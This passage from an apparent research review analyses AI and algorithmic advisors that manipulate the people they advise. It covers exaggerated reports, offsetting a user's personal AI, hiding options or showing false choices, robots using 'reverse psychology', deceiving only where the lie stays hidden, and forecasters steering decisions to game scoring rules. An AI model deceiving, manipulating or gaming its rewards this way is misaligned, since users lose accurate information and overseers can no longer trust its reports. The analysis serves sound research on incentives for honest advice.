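| 1 | Manager | 0.80 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Algorithm | 0.67 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Manager | 0.67 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Algorithm | 0.50 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Manager | 0.50 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 6 | Algorithm | 0.33 | 8 | 0.80 |

In round 1, the algorithm has to report the true odds, and the manager generously doubles them. In round 2, the algorithm reports half the true odds, which cancels the doubling. The manager then works out the true odds from the report and doubles them again. The two keep adjusting to each other in this way, and whoever moved last gets the decision they prefer.

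By round 20, the algorithm is dividing the odds by 1,024. It reports a chance of about 0.4% for this applicant and 0.1% for one whose true chance is 50%, so a screen that rounds to whole percentages would show 0% for both. In the limit, the algorithm reports 0% for everyone except people who are certain to repay, and the manager treats any report above 0% as 100%. The advice then carries almost no information, and the algorithm can no longer control how the manager responds.

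Before that point, a manager who knows the current rule can still recover the true chance from an exact report. But a new employee who doesn't know the rule and took the round 6 report at face value would see a 0.33 chance of repayment for a good applicant and probably turn them down. Xu and Dean do not model how a decider would detect the manipulation. A decider could use repayment records, since applicants reported to have a 0.67 chance of repaying would still repay 80% of the time.

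### Cheap talk

If the advisor and the person adjust to each other at the same time instead of taking turns, they can settle on vague advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved this for cheap talk, where nothing commits the advisor to telling the truth.

Suppose a patient's ideal dose of a drug is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and only the advisor knows it. The doctor wants to give the ideal dose, but the advisor's reward is highest if she gives 5 units more. If she believed the exact figures the advisor reported, the advisor would gain by adding 5 to each. She would learn to subtract 5, and the advisor would then gain by adding 10.

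Three broad messages avoid this spiral. The advisor says "low" if the ideal dose is below 13.3 units, "medium" if it is between 13.3 and 46.7, and "high" if it is above 46.7. The doctor gives the midpoint of each range: 6.7, 30 or 73.3 units. For a patient who needs 10 units, the advisor's preferred dose is 15. An honest "low" gets the patient 6.7 units, which is closer to 15 than the 30 units that "medium" would bring, so the advisor has no reason to exaggerate. The boundaries fall where the two neighbouring messages are equally good for the advisor.

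With a gap of 5 units, no arrangement with more than three ranges is stable. As the gap widens, the advice gets coarser. The error in this table is the root mean square difference between the dose the doctor gives and the ideal dose.

| Advisor's preferred excess | Most ranges possible | Doctor's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 7 | 6 units |
| 5 units | 3 | 13 units |
| 10 units | 2 | 18 units |
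| 25 units or more | 1 (no information) | 29 units |

These are the best cases. There is always another equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and the doctor ignores them. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such ranges exist and confirms the theorem. Xu and Dean adapt the result to their algorithm and judge, but leave out the extreme cases in which the algorithm and judge nearly agree.

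The advisor also loses from this vagueness. With a gap of 5 units, the doctor's dose typically misses the advisor's preferred one by about 14 units. If the advisor could make a binding commitment to report the exact ideal dose, the doctor's dose would miss by only 5. A slightly biased advisor would therefore benefit from an enforceable commitment to honesty, if the decider is alert enough to see through dishonest reports.

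How well coarse advice protects a sceptical decider depends on the advisor's private information being a single number. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study an expert who knows the outcome of every available action, in a setting where learning about one action tells the decider only a little about the others. They find an equilibrium in which the expert recommends the action that is best for the expert, and a fully rational decider takes it.

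Suppose a doctor is choosing among many drugs for a patient whose current one leaves their blood pressure 20 points too high. The advisor recommends a drug that would leave it 5 points too high, because that suits the manufacturer. The doctor may know all this and still accept. If the advisor had inflated a dose by a known amount, she could subtract that amount, but she has no similar way to correct the choice of a drug, and picking another one blindly might leave the patient worse off. The advisor can influence her this way only if its recommendation reveals little enough about the other drugs, or reveals things that make them look worse. An AI system that compares hundreds of treatments seems closer to this case than to the choice of a single dose, so a decider's knowledge of its bias may do little to limit its influence.

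### When people also ask a personal AI

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model an organization, such as a company or hospital, whose advisor's users sometimes also consult an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The organization can ask the assistant the same question, predict what users will hear, and shift its own recommendation in the opposite direction.

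Suppose a company's system is trying to bring a manager's sales forecast to 100. The manager's own estimate is already 100, and he normally averages it with the system's figure. His personal AI would tell him 80. If he consults it, he gives its answer a weight of one half, and his own estimate and the system's figure a quarter each.

If he never consults the personal AI, the system should report 100. If he always does, it should report 140, which brings his final forecast back to 100. If he consults it half the time, the best report is 108. His forecast is then 104 when he has not consulted the personal AI and 92 when he has. The system's loss, which is the average squared distance of his forecast from its target, is 40, compared with 50 if it had reported 100. Part of the harm falls on people who don't use a personal AI, because the report they receive is distorted to offset advice they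 never saw.

In general, let *p* be the probability that the person consults the personal AI, *r* the advisor's target and *s* the personal AI's answer. Let *t* be the weight on the personal AI relative to the combined weight on everything else, which is 1 in this example. The advisor's smallest possible loss is then

L = (r − s)² · p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

The loss is zero if the person never consults the personal AI or always does, because the advisor then knows what to offset. It peaks in between, at a *p* of two thirds in the example, and rises steadily as people trust the personal AI more. The best shift in the recommendation grows with *p*. As trust increases, the best shift first grows and then shrinks, because shifting the recommendation has little effect on people who consult a personal AI they trust heavily, and it still misleads everyone else.

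These results assume that the advisor knows how often people consult the personal AI and how they weigh each source. If the advisor cannot fully predict the personal AI's answer, some loss remains even when everyone consults one. In the example, a standard deviation of 10 in that answer would leave a loss of 25. If large adjustments have a downside, such as a penalty for departing from a standard recommendation, the advisor makes only part of the adjustment. The results also assume that the decider treats the advisor's number as an honest but imprecise estimate. A manager who realized that 140 was an adjusted figure would start correcting for it, as the loan manager did.

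Liu and Sinchaisri tested offsetting with 69 people on a university course, who made forecasts, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. Because the researchers already knew the right answers, they could place the company's recommendation exactly as far from the right answer as the personal AI's, but on the other side, so that the average of the two was exactly right. People's average error was 24.9 with offsetting and 30.3 without it, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so it is unclear whether offsetting helped. One likely reason the errors did not cancel is that people also hold on to their first guess. In earlier rounds with both kinds of advice, they gave that guess about a third of the weight.

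In another part of the experiment, participants had to type in a code to see the personal AI's advice. Twenty of the 69 never did so in ten rounds, and three did so every time. The formula uses a single probability *p* for everyone, but an advisor that kept records on each user could learn who usually gets the advice and who doesn't. For people with such fixed habits, it could offset the personal AI's advice with little loss.

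### Paying to be trusted

Rules or reputation may stop an advisor from altering its recommendations. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the advisor may then benefit from getting people to give those recommendations more weight, for instance by obtaining a certificate, adding an explanation feature or securing an endorsement. In their model, these steps make the advice seem more precise without changing its content.

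In the earlier example, with the system's report fixed at 100, the manager's forecast falls to 90 when he consults the personal AI, a loss of 100. If a certificate made him give the system three times the weight of his own estimate, while the personal AI kept twice the weight of his own estimate, his forecast would be 93.3 and the loss about 44. The certificate therefore reduces the loss by about 56 in each decision where he consults the personal AI. It makes no difference in the others, because his forecast is already on target.

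The spread of personal AI can also reduce the value of being trusted. If the manager's own estimate were 140, it would exactly offset the personal AI's estimate of 80, which has twice the weight. Extra trust in the company's system would then matter only when he did not consult the personal AI. The company should invest in being trusted if the expected reduction in its loss exceeds the cost. Wider use of personal AI can strengthen or weaken the case for investing, depending on where people's other sources of information lead them.

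An organization auditing an advisor therefore can't rule out a paid effort to increase reliance just because the recommendations are truthful. The extra trust from the certificate also improves decisions if the target is the correct answer, but it gives a self-serving recommendation more influence if the target serves the company.

### What the decider knows

Xu and Dean's model of control assumes that the human knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. Organizations often keep a person in charge because that person does know things the algorithm doesn't, and a correction that would help under the model's assumption can then do harm.

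Suppose a loan manager hears that a local factory is about to close. When the algorithm reports a 0.8 chance that one of its workers will repay, he halves the odds and acts on 0.67, which is correct given the closure. The log of his decisions would look the same if he were instead prejudiced against the workers. An algorithm that had learned his response function would report 0.89, so that he would halve those odds and act on 0.8. This steering would remove from the decision information that only he had. Xu and Dean suggest that an algorithm could ask the person for their private information, or try to separate it from their biases, but they leave both to future work.

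In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) models an organization that sees an algorithm's prediction and either acts on it or passes the decision to a person, who may have private information as well as different priorities. Passing the decision on is strictly better only when the person's information could lead them to either decision and the organization would agree with them in each case. Xu also proves that the most informative algorithm is not always the best one.

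For example, suppose a child protection agency wants to investigate any report with at least a 40% chance of being genuine, but its social worker, who has to do the work, investigates only those with at least a 60% chance. Half of 1,000 reports are genuine, and the worker's own impressions are right 80% of the time. Without an algorithm, he investigates 400 genuine reports and 100 groundless ones. The agency then introduces an algorithm that sorts the reports into 500 with a 25% chance of being genuine and 500 with a 75% chance. In the low-risk group, even a worrying impression raises the worker's estimate to only 57%, so he investigates none of them. The agency does best to investigate the whole high-risk group automatically, which covers 375 genuine reports and 125 groundless ones. It finds fewer genuine cases and wastes more effort than it did without the algorithm.

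The decider's private information also changes cheap talk, and sometimes makes the decider worse off. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example that fits the drug case. A patient needs 0, 50 or 100 units, each equally likely, and the advisor prefers to give about 33 units more than the patient needs. A doctor with no test of her own can learn from the advisor whether the patient needs any of the drug, because lying about a patient who needs none would lead her to give 75 units, far above the roughly 33 the advisor prefers.

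Once the doctor has a test that is right 70% of the time, the advisor gains by lying about a patient who needs nothing. After the lie, the test will usually lead the doctor to lower the dose to 50 units, which is closer to the advisor's preferred 33 than the zero she would give after an honest report. She can therefore no longer believe anything the advisor says. Relying on the test alone, she has a typical error of about 27 units, up from 20 before she had the test. The advisor is worse off too, but neither can restore the earlier arrangement unless the doctor can commit to not using the test.

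This is not a general rule. In Lai's *Expert advice for amateurs* (2014), the decider knows only whether the answer is above or below some threshold. Advice also becomes more biased in that model, but Moreno de Barreda notes that the decider still gains on average from having that knowledge. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) gives an example in which the decider's private information benefits the advisor. Moreno de Barreda also points to earlier work by Olszewski, in which the expert cares about seeming honest and the advice improves when the decider knows more, because the decider can check what the expert says against private information. A doctor's spot checks would improve an AI advisor's advice in this way only if the developers made the results count in its reward.

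## Theory: an advisor that shares the person's goals and still hides information

Most of the advisors discussed so far gained from decisions that were not best for the person deciding. An advisor that shares the person's goal doesn't have this conflict, but it can still serve that goal better by showing the person less information, showing something false, or recommending the opposite of what it has found to be best.

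### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and an AI, who receive the same reward. Only the person knows what earns the reward, so the AI has to learn this from what the person does. In a coding task, for example, the AI might not know which tests the finished program has to pass. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work had mostly used ten or so. Assistance games are a popular model of a well-behaved AI because learning what the person wants is part of the best strategy, so nobody has to program it in as a separate aim.

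Early analyses assumed that both players could see everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player may see things that the other cannot. It defines an action as interfering with the person's observations if the AI could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the world, but not vice versa. Deleting a line from a report is therefore interference, but skipping a report because writing it would delay treatment is not, since writing the report and skipping it have different effects on the world.

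An AI has no need to interfere with what a person sees if she already knows everything it knows. In one of the paper's examples, an AI installs software on a remote machine. The installation works half the time, and the AI can turn on a log that shows the person the result. She then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without the log, running it would lose 0.5 on average, so she doesn't. With the log, she runs it only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The best AI therefore turns on the log, even though the log may show that the AI failed. RLHF, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can create the opposite incentive. Emmons and colleagues cite work by Lang and others in which RLHF rewards a model for hiding error messages.

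### Hiding options to pass on what the AI knows

Suppose a person asks her computer which versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, she can install. Only some versions work with her other software, and only the AI knows which. It cannot send her a message, but it can delete versions from the list. If two of the five listed versions work, she has a 40% chance of picking a good one, which rises to 100% if the AI deletes the other three. Each deletion is interference, and Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of strategies in this game includes some interference.

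This is consistent with the standard result that extra information never hurts a rational person deciding alone, because the AI's choice of what to delete also carries information. Although each deletion on its own removes information, she can infer from the short list which versions will work if she knows that the AI deletes whatever won't. She could not have learned this from the full list.

Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of strategies in which the AI's policy does not interfere. If the AI's policy in an optimal pair does interfere, the AI can switch to a more informative policy with the same effects. The person then discards the extra information herself, so she decides exactly as before and the result is just as good. This swap fails for a single deletion. Restoring the full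 list removes the message that the AI's choice of deletions carried, and she cannot recreate it because she doesn't know which versions work.

The whole-policy definition also covers some behavior that few people would call hiding. For example, if the AI knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the person would have no effect except to show her that it is locked, so not trying it counts as interference.

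A person who knows the AI's policy can form calibrated beliefs no matter what the AI hides, so the paper calls this interference rather than deception. Users of real products rarely know the policy. The CUDA user doesn't need to know it, because she does as well as possible by treating the short list as complete. But she couldn't tell that list from one made by an advisor that had deleted a competitor's products.

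### Showing a false choice to learn a preference

The second incentive arises when the AI needs to learn what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines to run a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine uses graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the ordinary ones. The AI knows neither preference, and must later choose for her between a machine with graphics processors and one with ordinary processors. The right choice now is worth 1, and the right choice later is worth 10.

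Suppose both machines on offer now are ordinary ones from different makers, and each possible preference is equally likely. If the AI shows them truthfully, she picks the one from her favourite maker and earns 1. The AI learns nothing about the preference that matters more, so its later guess is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it displays one of them as a graphics machine, her choice reveals that preference. She gets her favourite maker only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the later choice is always right and worth 10, for a total of 10.5.

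She and the AI could earn the same 10.5 without a false display. She could pick the first machine to signal that she prefers graphics processors, and the second to signal that she doesn't. But she would have to know this code, and using it would sometimes mean giving up the machine she wanted. If she takes what she likes best at the time, as most people would, the AI does best by deceiving her for her own benefit.

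An AI can also set up choices that reveal a person's goals without faking anything. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) programmed robots to steer people towards situations in which people with different goals would act differently. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, the robot worked out the person's goal sooner than with other methods. In a game of hide-and-seek, the same technique helped a robot catch the person it was studying. Asking directly is often difficult because people leave out details. Someone who asks for oatmeal has not said whether they want it with milk or water, or which toppings they want, and a robot that asked about every such detail would be tiresome.

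### Making the choice easier

People make mistakes, and sometimes they make more of them when they see more. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error, Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of picking the better of two options depends on the gap in value between them:

P(better option) = 1/(1 + e^(−β·gap))

A person with a higher β is more careful. She rarely makes a mistake when the gap is large, but often does when it is small.

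In their example, she is choosing between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much. A summary shows only which is better, so after reading it she expects the better setting to be worth 4. With a β of 1, she picks correctly 98% of the time after reading the summary and earns 3.93 on average. After reading the full page, she picks correctly 99.9% of the time if the gap is 7 but only 73% of the time if it is 1, and earns 3.86 on average. The AI therefore shows her the summary.

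The advantage is under 2%, and it depends on exactly how careful she is. With a β of 0.5, the full page does better, at 3.71 to 3.52. The paper proves that for a low enough β, the extra detail never hurts, so this incentive gives the AI no reason to hide things from the people who err most. Errors in the model also depend only on the gap in value, so the calculation omits the trouble people have with long documents.

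### How much to hide

Hiding options can also waste what the person knows. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each with two scores between 0 and 1 that add up to its value. The person sees one score for each product, the AI sees the other score for some of them, and the AI can hide products before she chooses. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding all but one product. As she became more careful, hiding products did more harm. When the AI saw none of its scores, every product it hid made the result worse. The more scores it saw, the more it gained by hiding products.

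The tradeoff is easy to calculate if the person is perfectly careful and the AI sees all five of its scores and hides the worst-scoring products.

| Products hidden | Her score for the chosen product | The AI's score for it | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Hiding four products is no better than hiding none, because either way only one side's knowledge is used. If the AI could tell her its scores, she could add them to her own and get 1.48.

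### When telling the person is enough

Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the person everything it knows without penalty, it has an optimal strategy in which it never interferes. If she can also tell the AI what she wants, it doesn't need to offer her false choices either. The CUDA list could mark the versions that won't work instead of leaving them out. Messages don't remove the AI's incentive to interfere to make her choice easier, because in that case neither side knows anything the other doesn't.

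Real messages take time to read, and they help only if the person acts on them. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf will collapse if it grabs an item. The robot can go ahead, or it can ask the operator, who can then stop it. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator knows only that 30% of such grabs are unsafe, so she expects a gain of 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. The robot predicts this, so it grabs the item without asking, and the shelf collapses.

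If the operator treated every question from the robot as a warning, asking would be worthwhile. Tong shows that the operator can learn to do this over repeated rounds. The robot in this model cannot stop on its own. If it could refuse a dangerous job, it would not depend on the operator's reaction.

### Recommending the opposite

A person who doesn't know a robot's goal often assumes that its actions make sense and infers the goal from them. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, showed that a robot that takes this into account will choose its actions partly to influence what the person concludes. The same kind of planning can lead a robot to give bad advice to someone who distrusts it.

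*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot enters each site first and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which is slow to put on. The person then decides. They share the goal of keeping the combined loss from time and injuries low.

The person's trust is α/(α + β). Each correct recommendation adds 10 to α, and each wrong one adds 20 to β. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise does the opposite. Suppose trust is one third and the robot is sure that a site is safe. In the paper, entering without gear costs 6 and entering with it costs 50. If the robot honestly recommends no gear, the person will probably put it on, and the expected cost is 35. If it recommends gear, the expected cost is 21. A robot that maximizes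 only the task reward therefore recommends gear.

The bad advice also lowers trust, which makes the person's disobedience more predictable. Someone who always does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who always obeys, so the robot tends to push high trust up and low trust down. Mistakes change trust faster than successes do, so the robot pushes trust down even when trust starts slightly above one half. As the robot pushes trust down, its influence grows while its acceptance rate falls, so an auditor who looked only at acceptance would wrongly conclude that people were ignoring it.

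All of this depends on the assumed psychology. Guo and colleagues also simulated people who ignore a robot they distrust and use their own judgement. Bad advice gains nothing with them, and the robot did not manipulate them. The paper cites research in which people did the reverse of what someone told them, but its own results come entirely from simulation. Records of yes-or-no decisions would not easily show which model is right, since every override is the opposite of the recommendation. Choosing the wrong model is costly, though. When people began with a trust of 0.33 and used their own judgement, the average cost of a mission was 711 if the robot modelled them correctly and 809 if it expected reverse psychology. (These figures are for a robot with accurate sensors, as are the ones below.)

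### Rewarding the robot for gaining trust

To stop the manipulation, Guo and colleagues add a bonus for gaining trust to the robot's reward at site k:

R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k)·1(A_k)

Here R_m is the task reward, 1(A_k) is 1 if the recommendation raises trust and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bonus. λ(k) is 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)), which is about 30 at the first site, 15 at the third and almost nothing at the last. Bad advice saved about 15 in the example above, so the bonus outweighs that saving at the start.

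In the simulation, the robot with the bonus gave honest advice in most situations when several sites remained, but went back to manipulation at the last one. When people began with a trust of 0.67, the bonus barely affected the cost of the mission. When people prone to reverse psychology began at 0.33, the bonus raised the average cost from 768 to 833 and increased their final trust only from 0.22 to 0.35. However, the bonus lowered the cost from 809 to 763 when the robot wrongly expected reverse psychology.

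*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) replaces this bonus with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores the person's trust before (s) and after (s′) each step, and γ discounts later rewards. When these bonuses are added up over the interaction, the scores between the start and the end cancel out, so the robot cannot earn more by losing trust and winning it back. The designers can also cap in advance how much task performance can be given up. With a high cap, the simulated robot was honest in most situations, but its expected reward, bonus included, was highest when it started with a distrustful person, apparently because it had more trust to gain. That would be a problem if an advisor could influence people's trust before the scoring began.

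People in these missions find out at every site whether the advice was right. When people don't always find out, a robot can keep their trust by lying only when they won't learn the truth. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates the card game Cheat. A robot knows whether an opponent has lied about his cards and advises a partner on whether to challenge him. The cards are turned over only if the partner challenges. Otherwise, the partner never learns whether the advice was right, and their trust in the robot stays the same. The table shows how often the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a partner who distrusted it.

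| What the robot's reward counts | Opponent lied (cards turned over) | Opponent was honest (cards stay hidden) | Partner's accuracy when trust is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team result | 3,484 | 454 | 73% |
| Team result and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
| Team result, and trust only while it is low | 192 | 1,468 | 42% |

The version in the last row more than halved the total number of deceptions but more than tripled the number that the partner could not discover. Yu and colleagues present this as a good balance between trust and performance. It is hard to see what the partner gains from this version. A distrustful partner given random advice was right 53% of the time.

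A reward for trust can also lead a robot to hide its weaknesses. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used data from 222 people to model how trust changes while a person and a robot arm clear a table. They then simulated an arm that drops the wine glass 90% of the time. When the arm maximized trust, it reached for the glass first, because the person trusted it least at the start and would probably step in before seeing it fail. When it maximized the team's result, it first checked how much the person trusted it. If the person trusted it too much, it fumbled the water bottles on purpose so that they would take over when it reached for the glass. This policy scored better, at −1.36 against −1.65, but it also relied on a pretence. The arm could not speak, so it could not warn the person about the glass.

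Admitting a weakness can sometimes gain trust. In experiments in *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot's requests for help with difficult tasks seemed to increase people's trust in it. Rewarding an advisor for being trusted can therefore favour either candour or concealment, depending on how people react and what they can see.

There is little evidence from real people on whether a trust bonus prevents manipulation. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) gave one to a simulated drone that advised 45 people, but did not compare it with a drone that had no bonus. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) dropped the bonus and changed the robot's model of the person instead. In the new model, people who reject the robot's advice use their own imperfect judgement,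 which removes the robot's reason to manipulate them as long as the person and the robot weigh time and safety the same way. In a test with 12 students, the robot that learned and adopted each student's priorities won the most trust and agreement.

Designers could also reward a robot when people's trust matches its reliability, instead of rewarding it for high trust. The 2023 method of Guo and colleagues allows this, with a bonus for moving trust towards a chosen target. Setting that target requires knowing how reliable the robot is, and users' reported trust is a poor guide if they rarely see the robot fail.

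## Theory: scoring rules and competition that reward honest advice

Developers could reward an advisor only for accurate forecasts, and not for acceptance or trust. In the simple model of acceptance, an advisor rewarded this way gains nothing from being followed. But that holds only if someone checks every forecast, whatever the decider does. Many forecasts are about what will happen if the decider takes a particular option, and people usually see only the outcome of the option they take. An advisor can then raise its score by steering the decider towards an option with a predictable outcome.

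### Forecasts that change the decision

A proper scoring rule pays for forecasts in such a way that reporting one's true probabilities maximizes the expected payment. One of the best known is the quadratic score. An advisor that reports a probability *r* of success earns 1 − (1 − r)² if success follows and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

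The last term is the penalty for a false report, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is largest at even odds, and a forecaster who can't affect events can't reduce it.

Suppose a company asks an advisor how likely each of two products is to succeed. The true probabilities are 0.6 for product A and 0.1 for product B. The company launches whichever product the advisor rates more likely to succeed, and learns only how that one does. If the advisor is honest, the company launches A and the advisor's expected score is 0.76. If the advisor instead gives A a probability of 0.05 and forecasts B honestly, the company launches B and never finds out that the forecast for A was false. The advisor's expected score rises to 0.91 because B's outcome is easier to predict, while the company's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%.

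Other scores have the same flaw. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes an example with a logarithmic score, where the advisor gains by steering the decider from an option with a 50% chance of success to one with a 25% chance. The example comes from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that if the decider always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both the best choice and an honest forecast for it. According to *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011), Othman and Sandholm also proved that if the decider never chooses at random, no score can make honesty about every option strictly better than lying.

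A model could come to influence outcomes through its forecasts without anyone intending it. Hudson suggests that a model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or that competition between companies might favour models that influence outcomes. A model trained only on historical data could also start to do this once its forecasts begin to affect events.

### Paying for good outcomes

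The company could fix its problem by taking one point off the score whenever the product fails. An honest forecast then scores p² on average, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. Othman and Sandholm found this rule, and their impossibility result doesn't apply to it because it treats success and failure differently. Chen and Kash extend it to any number of outcomes. If the outcome is worth u to the decider and the forecast implied an expected value of U, the advisor scores 2Uu − U². As long as no option has a negative expected value, the advisor does best when its forecast leads the decider to the best option and implies that option's true expected value.

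A simpler scheme, which Hudson attributes to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), lets the advisor choose the option and rewards it in proportion to the value the decider gets. This aligns the advisor's incentives with the decider's.

Both methods require someone to assign a value to every outcome, which is easy for a product launch and very hard for a medical treatment or a public policy. The simpler scheme also doesn't give the decider forecasts, though these may be useful in themselves. Hudson adds that it can fail when the outcome changes the decider's values or ability to report them honestly. For instance, an advisor paid according to patients' reported satisfaction might gain by choosing a treatment that makes them easier to satisfy.

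### Choosing at random

A decider who sometimes takes each option can check the forecasts for all of them. Chen and Kash describe every scoring rule that rewards honesty for a given way of choosing. The easiest to use divides an ordinary proper score for the chosen option by the probability that the decider would choose it.

Suppose the company launches the better-looking product 90% of the time and the other 10%. An honest advisor expects 0.9 × (0.76/0.9) from A and 0.1 × (0.91/0.1) from B, or 1.67 in total. The launch probabilities cancel, so the advisor can't gain by changing them. Reporting a chance of 0.05 for A now lowers the expected total to 1.37.

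In return, the company has to launch the worse product one time in ten, which lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%. If it does so only one time in a hundred, it loses half a percentage point but has to multiply the score for that product by 100. Hudson points out that when a developer trains a model this way, the training needs more data the more rarely the worse product is chosen.

A larger difficulty is that this rule works only if every option has some chance of being chosen, including options that no responsible person would take. A hospital can't give one patient in a hundred a drug it believes to be harmful just to keep its advisor honest. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the same formula from a broader theorem and extend it to advisors who can hold only certain beliefs. They show that, for ordinary forecasts,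 such limits don't give the designer any new scoring rules. This holds, for example, when the designer knows that a forecaster thinks only in whole percentages.

The incentive to lie returns when several advisors revise one shared forecast, as traders do in a prediction market. Suppose each advisor earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast, using the rule that takes off a point for failure. The current forecast gives A a 0.8 chance of success, which is correct, and B a 0.3 chance. The next advisor knows that B's true chance is 0.75. If it reports 0.75, the company still launches A, and the advisor earns nothing because nobody finds out whether B would have succeeded. If it reports 0.81, the company launches B and the advisor expects a profit.

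Random choice alone doesn't solve this. Chen and Kash give an example in which the company picks each product with a probability proportional to its forecast and uses a score that would make a single advisor honest. An advisor who finds the forecasts already correct, at 0.8 and 0.7, gains by changing both to 0.75, and the company then can't tell which product is better. Dividing each advisor's improvement by the probability of the option chosen removes this gain, with the same drawback as before.

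### Offsetting an outside stake

So far the advisor has cared only about its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers an expert who also gains from the decision. For example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony asks a weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, about the chance of rain. The mayor can check the forecast because she will see whether it rains wherever the ceremony takes place.

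Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and a booking is worth 0.2 to the forecaster. The true chance is 40%. Under the quadratic score, raising the forecast to 50% lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.01 but secures the 0.2 from the booking. The mayor can remove this incentive by paying the forecaster an extra 0.2 whenever the ceremony is in the park. The forecaster then gets 0.2 either way, so misreporting only lowers the expected score.

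The mayor has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If she offers 0.15, the forecaster still gains 0.05 from a booking and will exaggerate whenever the true chance of rain is between about 28% and 50%. Multiplying the quadratic score by ten would narrow that range to between about 43% and 50%. Boutilier proves bounds of this kind on how far the expert will distort the forecast and how much the decider can lose. The penalty for lying only has to be steep near the forecasts at which the decision changes, which keeps the cost down. But an organization that doesn't know a vendor has a paying sponsor can't do this calculation.

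### Two advisors scored against each other

Hudson's own solution rewards each of two advisors with its score minus the other's. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither advisor gains from it. The method doesn't require a list of values or random choices.

Suppose the company hears from two advisors and, for each product, believes the more favourable forecast. If both are honest, each earns zero. If one gives A a chance of 0.05 and the other gives it 0.6, the company still launches A, and the first advisor loses 0.30 to the second. If one gives B a chance of 0.9, the company launches B, and an honest rival gains 0.64. If both understate A's chance, either could gain 0.30 by switching to the truth.

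Hudson proves that when a zero-sum rule scores two or more advisors who have the same information, the decider takes the best option in every equilibrium and gets an honest forecast for it. (In an equilibrium, no advisor can gain by changing only its own report.) Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and advisors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

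When the advisors disagree, the company may find it hard to keep believing the more favourable forecast. With two advisors, it can use the average instead, provided it ranks risky options consistently. In a larger group, one honest advisor may be unable to move the average far enough to expose a lie that all the others tell. The company can solve this by occasionally leaving a randomly chosen advisor out of the average. The method also works when there are many options. By repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, the company can find the best of a million in about 20 steps.

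The advisors still have little reason to forecast accurately for options the decider rejects. A decider who wants accurate forecasts for those options too can choose at random, but only among options they would be willing to take, so the hospital never has to use the harmful drug.

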